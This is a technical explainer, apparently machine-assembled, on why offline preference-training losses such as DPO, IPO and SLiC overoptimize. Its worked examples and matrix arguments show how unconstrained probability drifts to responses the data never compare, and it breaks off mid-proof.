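# Why offline preference objectives overoptimize without an explicit reward model

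## How offline preference training works, and the decline to be explained

A language model trained on large amounts of text can write fluently and still be a poor assistant, so developers add preference training. People, or another model in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training shifts the language model towards responses like the marked ones. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

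In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the first step. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, much as one would train a classifier. Two close relatives, IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), do the same with other loss functions. All three are offline preference objectives, meaning losses that train a model on a fixed set of ranked pairs without sampling new responses. These methods take little compute and work well at first, but after a certain point the model's responses often get worse, even though training appears to proceed normally.

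### From ranked pairs to the DPO loss

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and π(y | x) is the probability that a model, also called a policy, answers x with y. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on good answers. π_ref stays frozen for comparison while the trained model π_θ changes.

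The derivation needs a link between rankings and some underlying quality, and it takes that link from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that people prefer y_1 to y_2 is

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. This formula is a strong assumption about preferences. As Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, whatever they think of A and C. The derivation relies on the fact that only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to the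 reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

RLHF and DPO share a goal, which is high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Both averages are over responses sampled from π_θ. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes a given departure from π_ref.

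This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt (dropping x from the notation), the objective is a sum over all possible responses of π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the sum of π(y) · [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y) / β]. Now define a new distribution

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z, the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_opt into the quantity to minimize leaves KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π_opt. It is the reference policy with each response weighted up or down by its reward, and β controls how sharply. Take two responses that are equally likely under π_ref and whose rewards differ by 0.2.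 At β = 1 the better one becomes 1.2 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.1 it becomes 7.4 times as likely.

In practice nobody can compute Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

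r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so β log Z cancels. Putting the trained policy in the place of π_opt and maximizing the likelihood of the observed rankings gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) ).

The quantity β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality. Any reward function equals some implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

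### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the dispreferred one 0.04. Real responses are far less likely than this, but the loss depends only on probability ratios. Before training, π_θ equals π_ref, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. The log ratios are then log 1.5 = 0.405 and log 0.25 = −1.386, a difference of 1.792. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.179, the implied chance that people prefer y_w is 54.5%, and the loss is 0.608.

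With β = 1, the same probabilities imply a chance of 6/7 and a loss of 0.154. To reach 6/7 at β = 0.1, the odds between the two responses would have to shift by a factor of 6^10, or about 60 million. Spread over 50 tokens, that takes only a modest change at each one. A small β therefore lets the model change a great deal before the loss becomes low.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Trained probabilities of 0.015 and 0.005 would give the same 0.608, even though the preferred response would then be less likely than it was at the start.

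Each gradient step pushes log π_θ(y_w) up and log π_θ(y_l) down, weighted by β times the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ranking. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

### The general loss

Nothing in the argument depends on the logistic function in particular. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treated reward learning as binary classification and wrote the whole family as the average of g(z) over the training pairs, where z is the margin of implicit rewards and g is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. They showed that the global minimum of any such loss is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward function that minimizes the same g. DPO, IPO and SLiC differ only in the choice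 of g:

| Objective | g(z) | z = 0 | z = 0.18 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

The column for 0.18 is the worked pair. The right-hand columns show how the methods differ. A larger margin always reduces DPO's loss a little, SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1, and IPO pulls the margin back if it exceeds its target. IPO's designers chose this behavior with near-certain preferences in mind. (The original SLiC also has a supervised term, which the general form omits.) The target for the difference of log ratios is 1/β in the table's version of IPO but 1/(2β) in the formula in *BPO* (2024), so the same β sets different targets in different papers.

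### Overoptimization, overfitting and coverage

Overoptimization means that further optimization of the training objective makes true quality worse. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which performance improves on the training data but deteriorates on held-out data. A model that shows no overfitting on preference pairs can still overoptimize, because the policy generates its own responses, and these may include ones for which the data contain no evidence of quality. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes overoptimization as "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon".

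Suppose every summary in a dataset has between 20 and 50 words, and the trained model's summaries drift towards 90. The held-back pairs also contain only summaries of 20 to 50 words, so even if the model ranks every pair correctly, we learn almost nothing about the summaries it now writes. Huang and colleagues see support for their view in the success of online methods, which reduce the problem by collecting new judgements on the model's current outputs.

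Coverage is how well the compared responses represent the responses that a given policy would produce. For data sampled from π_ref, Huang and colleagues measure it by averaging π(y) / π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. If a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 under π_ref, the reference policy itself scores 1, the lowest and best possible score. A policy that always gives the first response scores 1.1, and one that always gives the third scores 100. A thousand sampled pairs would contain the third response about 20 times, which is little evidence for judging a policy that gives no other response.

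The coefficient governs how much data an algorithm needs. The best guarantees depend only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match (single-policy concentrability). Weaker guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy the model could become (all-policy concentrability). According to Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, DPO's guarantees are of this weaker kind. Public datasets often contain responses from other models, such as GPT-4. For these cases, Barla and colleagues replace π_ref in the denominator with the distribution that produced the data.

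### Quality rises, then falls

In the first DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones in the TL;DR dataset about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best setting. But in the dialogue experiments, performance fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether this was overoptimization.

A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the question systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), the three losses in the table and seven values of β, 63 combinations in all. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, then trained it for one epoch, a single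 pass through the pairs. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, seeing the two summaries in random order to avoid position bias.

For all three losses, win rate across models rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy increased. The same pattern appeared within single runs. With a small β, which constrains the divergence only loosely, win rate in most 6.9B runs peaked within the first 25% of the epoch and then declined as the divergence kept growing.

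That timing is hard to explain by memorization. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, the first 150 of them at a reduced learning rate. Training had not yet repeated any pair. The model got worse while learning from new judgements of the same kind and from the same source as those that had just improved it.

The decline varied with model size. The 1B models diverged furthest and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Answer length was a plausible cause, since DPO tends to amplify any preference for longer answers in the data, so the team also trained 2.8B models with a length correction. The correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but the decline remained and may have worsened. Gemma2-2b, a newer model, declined in the same way on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue,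 under both DPO and SLiC.

A similar test complicates IPO's better results. Tang and colleagues ran it on summarization a few months earlier, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge and 20,000 training steps per run. They also saw quality rise and then fall, but the curves for different losses looked alike, with similar peaks at similar KL divergences. At large β, they found that IPO's squared loss kept the divergence lower than the logistic loss did. The two studies' results are consistent if IPO's advantage lies mostly in how far a given β lets the model move. In that case, IPO's quality would start to fall later at the same β, but IPO would be no safer at the same KL divergence.

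### The usual gauges miss it

Loss and implicit reward accuracy are easier to measure than win rate, but neither predicted it well in the 2024 experiments. Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both rank pairs better and write better summaries. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. Loss predicted win rate no better, whereas in pretraining a lower loss generally goes with a better model.

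Zhang and Ranganath explain why one should expect this. Accuracy weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, while win rate weights each response by how often the model writes it. The model may hardly ever produce the responses in the dataset. They prove that improving the DPO objective does not necessarily improve the win rate, and recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

Barla and colleagues later found the same pattern when they trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Llama-3.1, Zephyr and Mistral) with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4-scored responses from many models. Win rates against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one, and higher evaluation losses went with better win rates. These runs made several passes over the data, so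 repetition may have contributed to the decline, which it could not have done in the Pythia runs. The judge was Llama-3-70B, so the decline is harder to attribute to a quirk of GPT-4.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the decline is distinct from overfitting. The researchers trained a model with DPO on human judgements of dialogue. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell, even though accuracy on held-out pairs, the standard test of generalization, kept improving.

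There are signs of the same decline outside chat and summarization. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that carry out customer-service tasks. One helped in three domains, another collapsed to a score of 0.01 in banking, and a third lost earlier abilities in the airline and retail tasks. Whether the correct responses still had a positive implicit reward (that is, were more likely than under the reference policy) was a better guide to a good checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy. Sixteen configurations on one benchmark are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the other results.

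In RLHF, the usual explanation for such a decline is that the language model finds responses that the reward model scores too highly, and training then makes those responses more common. An offline run has no separate reward model, and the language model generates no responses during training. It only fits existing comparisons. At every step, its policy is also the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the policy cannot be optimized further against that reward. Yet quality rises and falls much as it does in RLHF, which raises the question of what the extra training overoptimizes when there is no proxy to exploit.

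## Responses the data never compare

An offline preference loss can determine the difference in implicit reward between two responses that annotators compared, but not their total probability or how the model divides the remaining probability among all other responses. Policies of very different quality can therefore have the same loss.

Halving both trained probabilities of the worked pair did not change its loss. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) generalize this in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. Multiplying π_θ(y_w) and π_θ(y_l) by the same number M puts a log M term in both implicit rewards, and the two terms cancel from the margin. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns. In their example β is 1, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and the target is a 10/11 chance of preferring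 y_w. Any two probabilities with a ratio of 20 reach that target, including (0.4, 0.02), which raises both responses, and (0.001, 0.00005), which lowers both. (The paper prints the second pair as 0.001 and 0.0002, which has a ratio of 5, but this slip does not affect the argument.) The two probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, at about 0.95 and 0.05, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

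### Three policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. Four annotators compare y1 with y2, and three of them prefer y1. Nobody compares y3 with anything. With β = 1, the margin m is log(π(y1) / π(y2)), because the reference probabilities cancel, and the average DPO loss is

−(3/4) log σ(m) − (1/4) log σ(−m).

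The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 3/4, which means y1 is three times as likely as y2. Every policy with that ratio minimizes the loss. To show how much these policies can differ in quality, we give y1 a true reward of log 3 (about 1.1) and y2 a reward of 0, which matches the labels exactly, and we try two values for y3.

| Policy (y1, y2, y3) | DPO loss | Average reward if y3 is worth −2 | Average reward if y3 is worth 2 |
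|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.693 | −0.30 | 1.03 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.562 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.562 | −0.87 | 1.53 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) | 0.562 | −1.89 | 1.95 |

If y3 is bad, only the first trained policy improves on the reference, and the other two are worse than no training at all. If y3 is good, the order reverses. No number of further comparisons between y1 and y2 would help to choose. The KL-regularized goal from which DPO derives does have a single best policy in each case, roughly (0.73, 0.24, 0.03) if y3 is bad and (0.26, 0.09, 0.65) if it is good. Both have the fitted ratio of 3, so the labels support them equally. (The reverse KL divergence would distinguish the three trained policies, but the pairwise loss does not contain it, and it can be as large as one likes if y3 is rare enough under π_ref.)

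### Comparisons as rows of a matrix

In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues worked out the general argument for a method that trains robot controllers, among other things, and includes DPO as a special case. Rafailov and colleagues adapted the argument to language models in their 2024 study.

Let ℓ be the vector with an entry log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for every possible prompt x and response y. Each comparison is a vector q of the same length, with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the dispreferred one and 0 elsewhere. The margin is β times the dot product of q and ℓ. If the matrix Q has these comparison vectors as its rows, the loss depends on the policy only through Qℓ.

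The null space of Q is the set of all changes u for which Qu = 0. Adding such a change to ℓ leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In the example, the rows of Q are (1, −1, 0) for the three annotators who preferred y1 and (−1, 1, 0) for the fourth. The null space contains every change of the form (a, a, b), which moves y1 and y2 by the same amount and y3 by any amount. Adding (log 0.5, log 0.5, log 3) to ℓ turns the first trained policy into the second.

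A policy's probabilities must sum to one, which removes some of this freedom. Hejna and colleagues list this constraint as an advantage of learning a policy directly, since adding the same constant to every response's log-probability would change the sum. But the constraint removes only that one direction for each prompt. In the example, it makes b depend on a but leaves y3's share free.

Consider a graph with a point for each response to a prompt and a line between any two responses that annotators compared. Qu = 0 requires u to have the same value at both ends of every line, so u must be constant within each connected group of responses but can take any value on each group. A response that nobody compared forms its own group. If a prompt has N possible responses and only one pair was compared, there are N − 1 groups. Normalization then leaves N − 2 free numbers out of the N − 1 that describe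 the policy, so the comparison has fixed one. Each further comparison fixes at most one more, and almost all of them stay free because N is vastly larger than any dataset.

The count does not depend on the shape of the loss function g, so it applies to DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC leaves slightly more undetermined than the other two because its loss is flat once a margin exceeds 1. Even the differences between compared responses are therefore not fixed exactly.

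### The condition that always holds

Rafailov and colleagues state the result as a proposition with two conditions:

1. Some nonzero change lies in the null space of Q and affects only responses in the dataset.
2. Every prompt has at least one response that is not in the dataset.

If both conditions hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on responses outside the data. The proof starts from any minimum and adds a change that satisfies the first condition and lowers the probability of at least one response. The margins stay the same, but the probabilities may no longer sum to one. A second change, to a response outside the data, restores the total without altering any margin, because no comparison involves that response.

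The second condition is easy to meet, since no dataset contains every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues call the first one harder to meet and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. In their example, the data contain one comparison favoring y1 over y2 and another favoring y2 over y1, but none involving y3. The loss is then lowest whenever y1 and y2 are equally likely, and they give (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as two such policies. The second is strictly a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Hejna and colleagues instead compare (0.5, 0.5, 0) with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which avoids this problem.

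Any dataset with at least one comparison meets the first condition, whether or not its labels conflict. Lowering the log-probability of both responses in a compared pair by the same amount leaves their margin unchanged. If either response also appears in another pair, its partner there must be lowered by the same amount, and so on through the whole connected group. This changes only responses in the dataset and preserves every margin, as the condition requires. The overall level of log-probabilities in each connected group is therefore free to vary.

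Conflicting labels matter for a different reason, which is that they let DPO's loss reach a minimum. Hejna and colleagues show that if c1 annotators prefer y1 and c2 prefer y2, the best fit makes the difference in implicit reward equal to log(c1 / c2). This difference is log 3 in the example, but it is infinite if c2 is zero. With a single label on a pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and no policy attains the lowest value. The proposition then has no minimum to start from, but applying the same shift to any policy at any point in training still gives another policy with an identical loss.

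*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) analyzes the single-label case. It assumes that each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter in the model. DPO's loss then approaches its lowest value as the probability of the dispreferred responses goes to zero, provided every preferred response keeps some probability, however little. The optimal policies therefore include some that put nearly all their probability on responses outside the data and almost none on the preferred ones. In this setting, β affects how fast training approaches such a policy but doesn't rule any out. Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumptions are more realistic than they look, since datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

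### An experiment on a small tree

Nobody can list every response a real language model could give and see how training shifted probability among them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore built a toy problem small enough to do this. The policy chooses one of three actions three times in a row, much as a language model chooses one token after another, so there are 27 possible sequences. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which applies the same weights at every step.

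Training followed the usual two stages. The network first imitated three sequences, 0-0-0, 1-1-0 and 2-2-2. It then trained on a single comparison, in which 1-1-0 was preferred to 0-0-0, with DPO, IPO or SLiC as the loss and β at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. By the count above, one comparison fixes one of the 26 numbers that describe a policy over 27 sequences.

Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the preference data and gathered on a few of them. The probability of both compared sequences fell, sometimes by a lot in the IPO and SLiC runs. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when preferred responses lose probability during preference training and other responses gain it. The trends were similar at every β.

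One DPO run at β = 0.1 looked better because the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but when Rafailov and colleagues repeated the run three times, they got noisy curves. They attribute the noise to the loss having many solutions, which put different amounts of probability on unseen sequences. That is a reasonable interpretation, although an unstable optimizer could also produce noisy curves on a loss with only one solution. The experiment is good evidence that training moves probability to sequences the loss doesn't constrain. It doesn't measure any resulting harm, because the tree has no true reward to show whether the favored sequences were worse than the ones they replaced.

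### IPO has the same gap

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, proves that the IPO loss has exactly one minimum. The proof depends on an assumption about coverage, so it does not by itself exempt IPO from the argument. A distribution's support is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. The theorem assumes that π_ref has the same support as μ, the distribution that produces the compared responses, and it considers only policies with that support.

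The proof writes each policy in terms of scores s(y), with π(y) proportional to exp(s(y)). The loss is then a quadratic function of the scores, and its curvature comes from the sum of

μ(y) μ(y′) (s(y) − s(y′))²

over all pairs of responses. This sum stays at zero only if all the scores move together, which doesn't change the policy, so the minimum is unique. In the language of connected groups, a μ that is positive everywhere joins every response to every other and leaves a single group. But if μ(y3) = 0, every term that contains s(y3) disappears, and y3 can take any share.

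Azar and colleagues give this counterexample themselves, in an appendix. The reference policy is uniform over three actions, and μ is split evenly between y1 and y2. Every policy (p, q, 1 − p − q) with the right ratio of p to q is then a global minimum of the IPO loss. If everyone prefers y1 to y2, their formula gives a ratio of exp(1 / (2β)), which is 3 when β is about 0.46. With that β, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) are all minima of the IPO loss as well.

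If π_ref itself wrote the compared responses, μ and π_ref have the same support, because a language model gives every response some tiny probability. But the theorem is about the average over everything μ could produce, so it does not apply to actual training, which uses a finite sample whose support is only the responses in the dataset.

Azar and colleagues write that IPO always regularizes its solution towards π_ref. Jiang and colleagues object that IPO keeps the ratio π(y_w) / π(y_l) near its value under π_ref without keeping π(y) itself near π_ref(y). The three policies above support the objection, since they all have the same ratio but their probabilities for y3 range from 20% to 96%. IPO's loss places no constraint on unseen responses, so such a constraint cannot explain why IPO declined less than DPO in the Pythia summarization runs. IPO's limit on the margin may still have reduced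 the drift indirectly, by ending the updates sooner.

IPO's loss has no term that restrains unseen actions, although another experiment in Azar and colleagues' paper appears to suggest that it does. The dataset contains two conflicting labels for the actions y_a and y_b, and none for y_c. Azar and colleagues report that IPO changed the probability of y_c gradually as β varied, while DPO ignored the reference policy. But with the dataset as printed, neither loss depends on the score of y_c, and both are lowest when y_a and y_b are equally likely, which they already are at a uniform start, so the reported difference must have another cause.

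### Shared parameters

In a neural network, training can't set the probability of each response independently, although the argument so far assumes it can. The same weights produce every response, so an update that makes one good summary more likely also makes similar summaries more likely. On this objection, training also constrains the probabilities of responses outside the data, and many of the bad minima may be out of reach.

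The objection is right that preference training would hardly be worth doing without this sharing, since a judgement on one summary would not improve any other. It is also right that the freedom the loss leaves is present throughout training, including the early period when win rates rise, so it cannot by itself explain when quality starts to fall. The null space describes which policies the loss permits but does not determine which of them gradient training reaches.

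Sharing does not make the solution unique, however. A small change in the weights changes all the log-probabilities, and therefore all the margins, approximately linearly. With 92,000 comparisons and a billion weights, at least 999.9 million independent directions in weight space leave every margin unchanged to first order. Some of these directions don't affect the model's output, because networks contain redundant weights, but there is no reason to expect that of all of them.

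Sharing parameters across responses also doesn't guarantee that unseen responses get appropriate probabilities. Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, in which a response's probability depends only on how often it uses each word. The model has one parameter per word, so every response shares parameters with many others. They prove that when DPO trains on a pair of responses of equal length, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises and usually falls. The preferred response also loses probability relative to a response that just repeats whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the dispreferred one.

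In a simple example, the vocabulary is "short", "clear" and "dull", and all two-word responses are equally likely at the start. Annotators prefer "short clear" to "short dull". Each DPO step raises the score of "clear", lowers that of "dull" by the same amount and leaves that of "short" unchanged. The log odds in the table are the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's.

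| Log odds | "short clear" (preferred) | "short dull" (dispreferred) | "clear clear" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

The preferred response's probability rises at first, then drops below its starting point, while the loss falls throughout. By the end, the model answers "clear clear" nine times out of ten, although nobody has judged that response. The shared parameters shift probability to it. They give the unseen response a definite value in place of an arbitrary one, but that value comes from the words it shares with the pair, not from evidence of its quality. A real language model accounts for word order and context, so it would seldom fail this crudely, but the same thing can happen with subtler features such as length or tone.

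Sharing also explains how the three-response example can apply to real models, where any single response has very little probability. If each of a summary's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole summary has a probability of about 10^−15. Lowering the probability of only the two summaries in a pair would free almost no probability for other responses. The drift can matter only if the probabilities of many similar responses fall too. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the preferred and dispreferred responses declined gradually during DPO training, and suggests that the probabilities of similar responses probably declined as well. That is plausible given how networks generalize, but the measurement covers only the two responses.

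### Adding the missing constraint

If the decline happens because the loss leaves absolute likelihoods undetermined, a loss that determines them should prevent it. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They call the problem likelihood underdetermination and trace it by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. The first part raises or lowers each response according to how often it wins. The second is a regularizer that penalizes any difference in implicit reward between two responses, whichever one annotators preferred. The regularizer needs no labels, so it could in principle be computed over all possible responses, but DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs.

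Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regularizer, if an optimum exists, every unseen response has the same ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) there. Responses that win more than half the time have a higher ratio, and those that lose more than half the time have a lower one. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so their method, PRO, treats all unseen responses as a single item whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. For pairwise data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with artificial ties between each labelled response and this item.

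In matrix terms, the ties are extra rows that join all the responses into one connected group. In the three-response example, if we tie y3 to both y1 and y2 and weight all three comparisons equally, the minimum becomes unique, at about (0.45, 0.23, 0.32), and y3 stays close to its reference share of one third. But the ties also lower the ratio of y1 to y2 from 3 to 2, and they assume that y3 is as good as the others, which no annotator has judged it to be.

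The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on dialogue data with β = 0.1. Under DPO, responses grew sharply longer during training, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell substantially. Under PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values. This supports the explanation, since the labels and the model were the same and the main change was the added constraint. However, the ties also weaken the preference signal, which may account for some of the stability. On a second model, Mistral-7B, DPO and pairwise PRO had almost equal win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark (19.8% and 19.6%) when each used its best β, though PRO did better on several other tests.

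The reason PRO works is also less obvious than it seems. In a real language model, the unseen responses together have a probability of almost exactly one, both before and after training. Fixing their total therefore constrains them very little, and PRO doesn't determine how that total is divided among them, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The ties mainly hold the labelled responses near their reference probabilities. If this keeps the model's own outputs from degrading, it must do so through shared parameters, by keeping similar responses near their reference probabilities too.

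The same experiment included KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked as desired or undesired. Guo and colleagues expected KTO to avoid the problem because it does not contrast pairs, but its average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate dropped by 6.64%. Offline training can therefore fail for reasons other than an unconstrained overall level.

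## A KL penalty applied only to the training pairs

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, and the penalty's coefficient, β, remains in the final loss. Reverse KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the trained model, but offline training never samples any. The loss can therefore penalize departures from the reference policy, π_ref, only on the responses in the training pairs. A larger β does not guarantee that the model stays close to π_ref on other responses.

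### What β does in an offline loss

Tang and colleagues made the difference precise by expanding the general loss for policies close to the reference. Let ρ be the difference between the log ratios of the two responses in a pair, so that the margin is βρ. When ρ is small,

E[g(βρ)] ≈ g(0) + g′(0) β · E[ρ] + ½ g″(0) β² · E[ρ²],

where the averages are over the training pairs. Since g′(0) is negative, the term in E[ρ] favors the preferred response. The term in E[ρ²] is the penalty, which is smallest when the two responses keep the relative probability they had under π_ref. For DPO, g′(0) is −1/2 and g″(0) is 1/4, and for IPO they are −2 and 2. Near the reference, DPO at a given β therefore restrains the model about as much as IPO does at half that β.

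The gradient of the KL divergence has almost the same form as the offline penalty's. It equals the average gradient of ½ (log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)))² over responses sampled from π_θ. Both penalties push squared log ratios towards zero, but the offline penalty uses the dataset's responses and the KL penalty uses the model's own. If π_ref generated the dataset, the two sets of responses are similar when training starts and become less so as the model changes.

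The three-response example from the previous section, with β = 1 and y3 never compared, shows how much the two can differ. The table gives the reverse KL divergence of the same three trained policies when y3 is common, uncommon or very rare under π_ref, with y1 and y2 splitting the remaining probability equally. The DPO loss is 0.562 for every cell.

| Trained policy (y1, y2, y3) | π_ref(y3) = 1/3 | π_ref(y3) = 1% | π_ref(y3) = one in a million |
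|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.20 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) | 0.91 | 4.3 | 13.1 |

Raising β changes only the best ratio between the probabilities of y1 and y2. At β = 10 this ratio drops from 3 to about 1.12, but a policy that keeps it and gives y3 a probability of 99% still has the lowest possible loss.

In real training β has more influence than this, because a large β lets the loss settle before the model has moved far. Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the offline penalty while training 700-million-parameter summarization models with the IPO loss. At large β the two rose together, with the KL divergence about ten times the size of the offline penalty. At small β the offline penalty grew quickly and the two were much less closely related. They also built a toy example in which the reference is a mixture of three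 bell curves and training can only shift it sideways. The offline penalty there has several local minima away from zero shift, so a model can settle into one and stay far from the reference. β therefore controls the KL divergence indirectly, and does so least once the model has moved a long way.

### Global and local coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study how well the data must cover the possible responses to guarantee the performance of DPO and of RLHF. They assume that the compared responses were sampled from π_ref and that the true reward r* is bounded. They evaluate a policy by J(π), the KL-regularized objective that both methods share, computed with r*.

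Global coverage holds if there is a number C_glo such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy, prompt and response. If a policy may put all its probability on one response, this requires π_ref to give every response a probability of at least 1 / C_glo. Local KL-ball coverage asks for the same kind of bound, with a constant C_ε, but only for policies whose reverse KL divergence from π_ref is at most ε. The coverage coefficient described earlier averages the probability ratio over a policy's own responses, whereas both of these conditions concern the largest ratio.

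Global coverage is a very strong demand on a language model. With about 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens, the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−235, so C_glo is at least 10^235. C_ε is never larger than C_glo, since fewer policies have to satisfy the bound. (It can still be very large, because a small KL divergence does not rule out a huge ratio on a single response.)

### Accurate on the data, unbounded elsewhere

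Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO can fail completely even when its implicit reward is accurate on the data. They assume that the implicit reward, with the constant β log Z added back, has a mean squared error of at most ε relative to r* over responses from π_ref. This assumption favors DPO, since only differences in reward can be learned from rankings. Even so, some policy that meets the assumption has J(π) = −∞.

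The proof needs only three responses. Let π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0), β = 1 and ε = 0.01, and let the true rewards of y1 and y2 be log 3 and 0.

1. The optimal policy weights π_ref by exp(r*/β), which gives (0.75, 0.25, 0).
2. Take a policy whose implicit reward is too low by √ε = 0.1 on both y1 and y2. This multiplies both optimal probabilities by exp(−0.1), or 0.905, and leaves 0.679 and 0.226.
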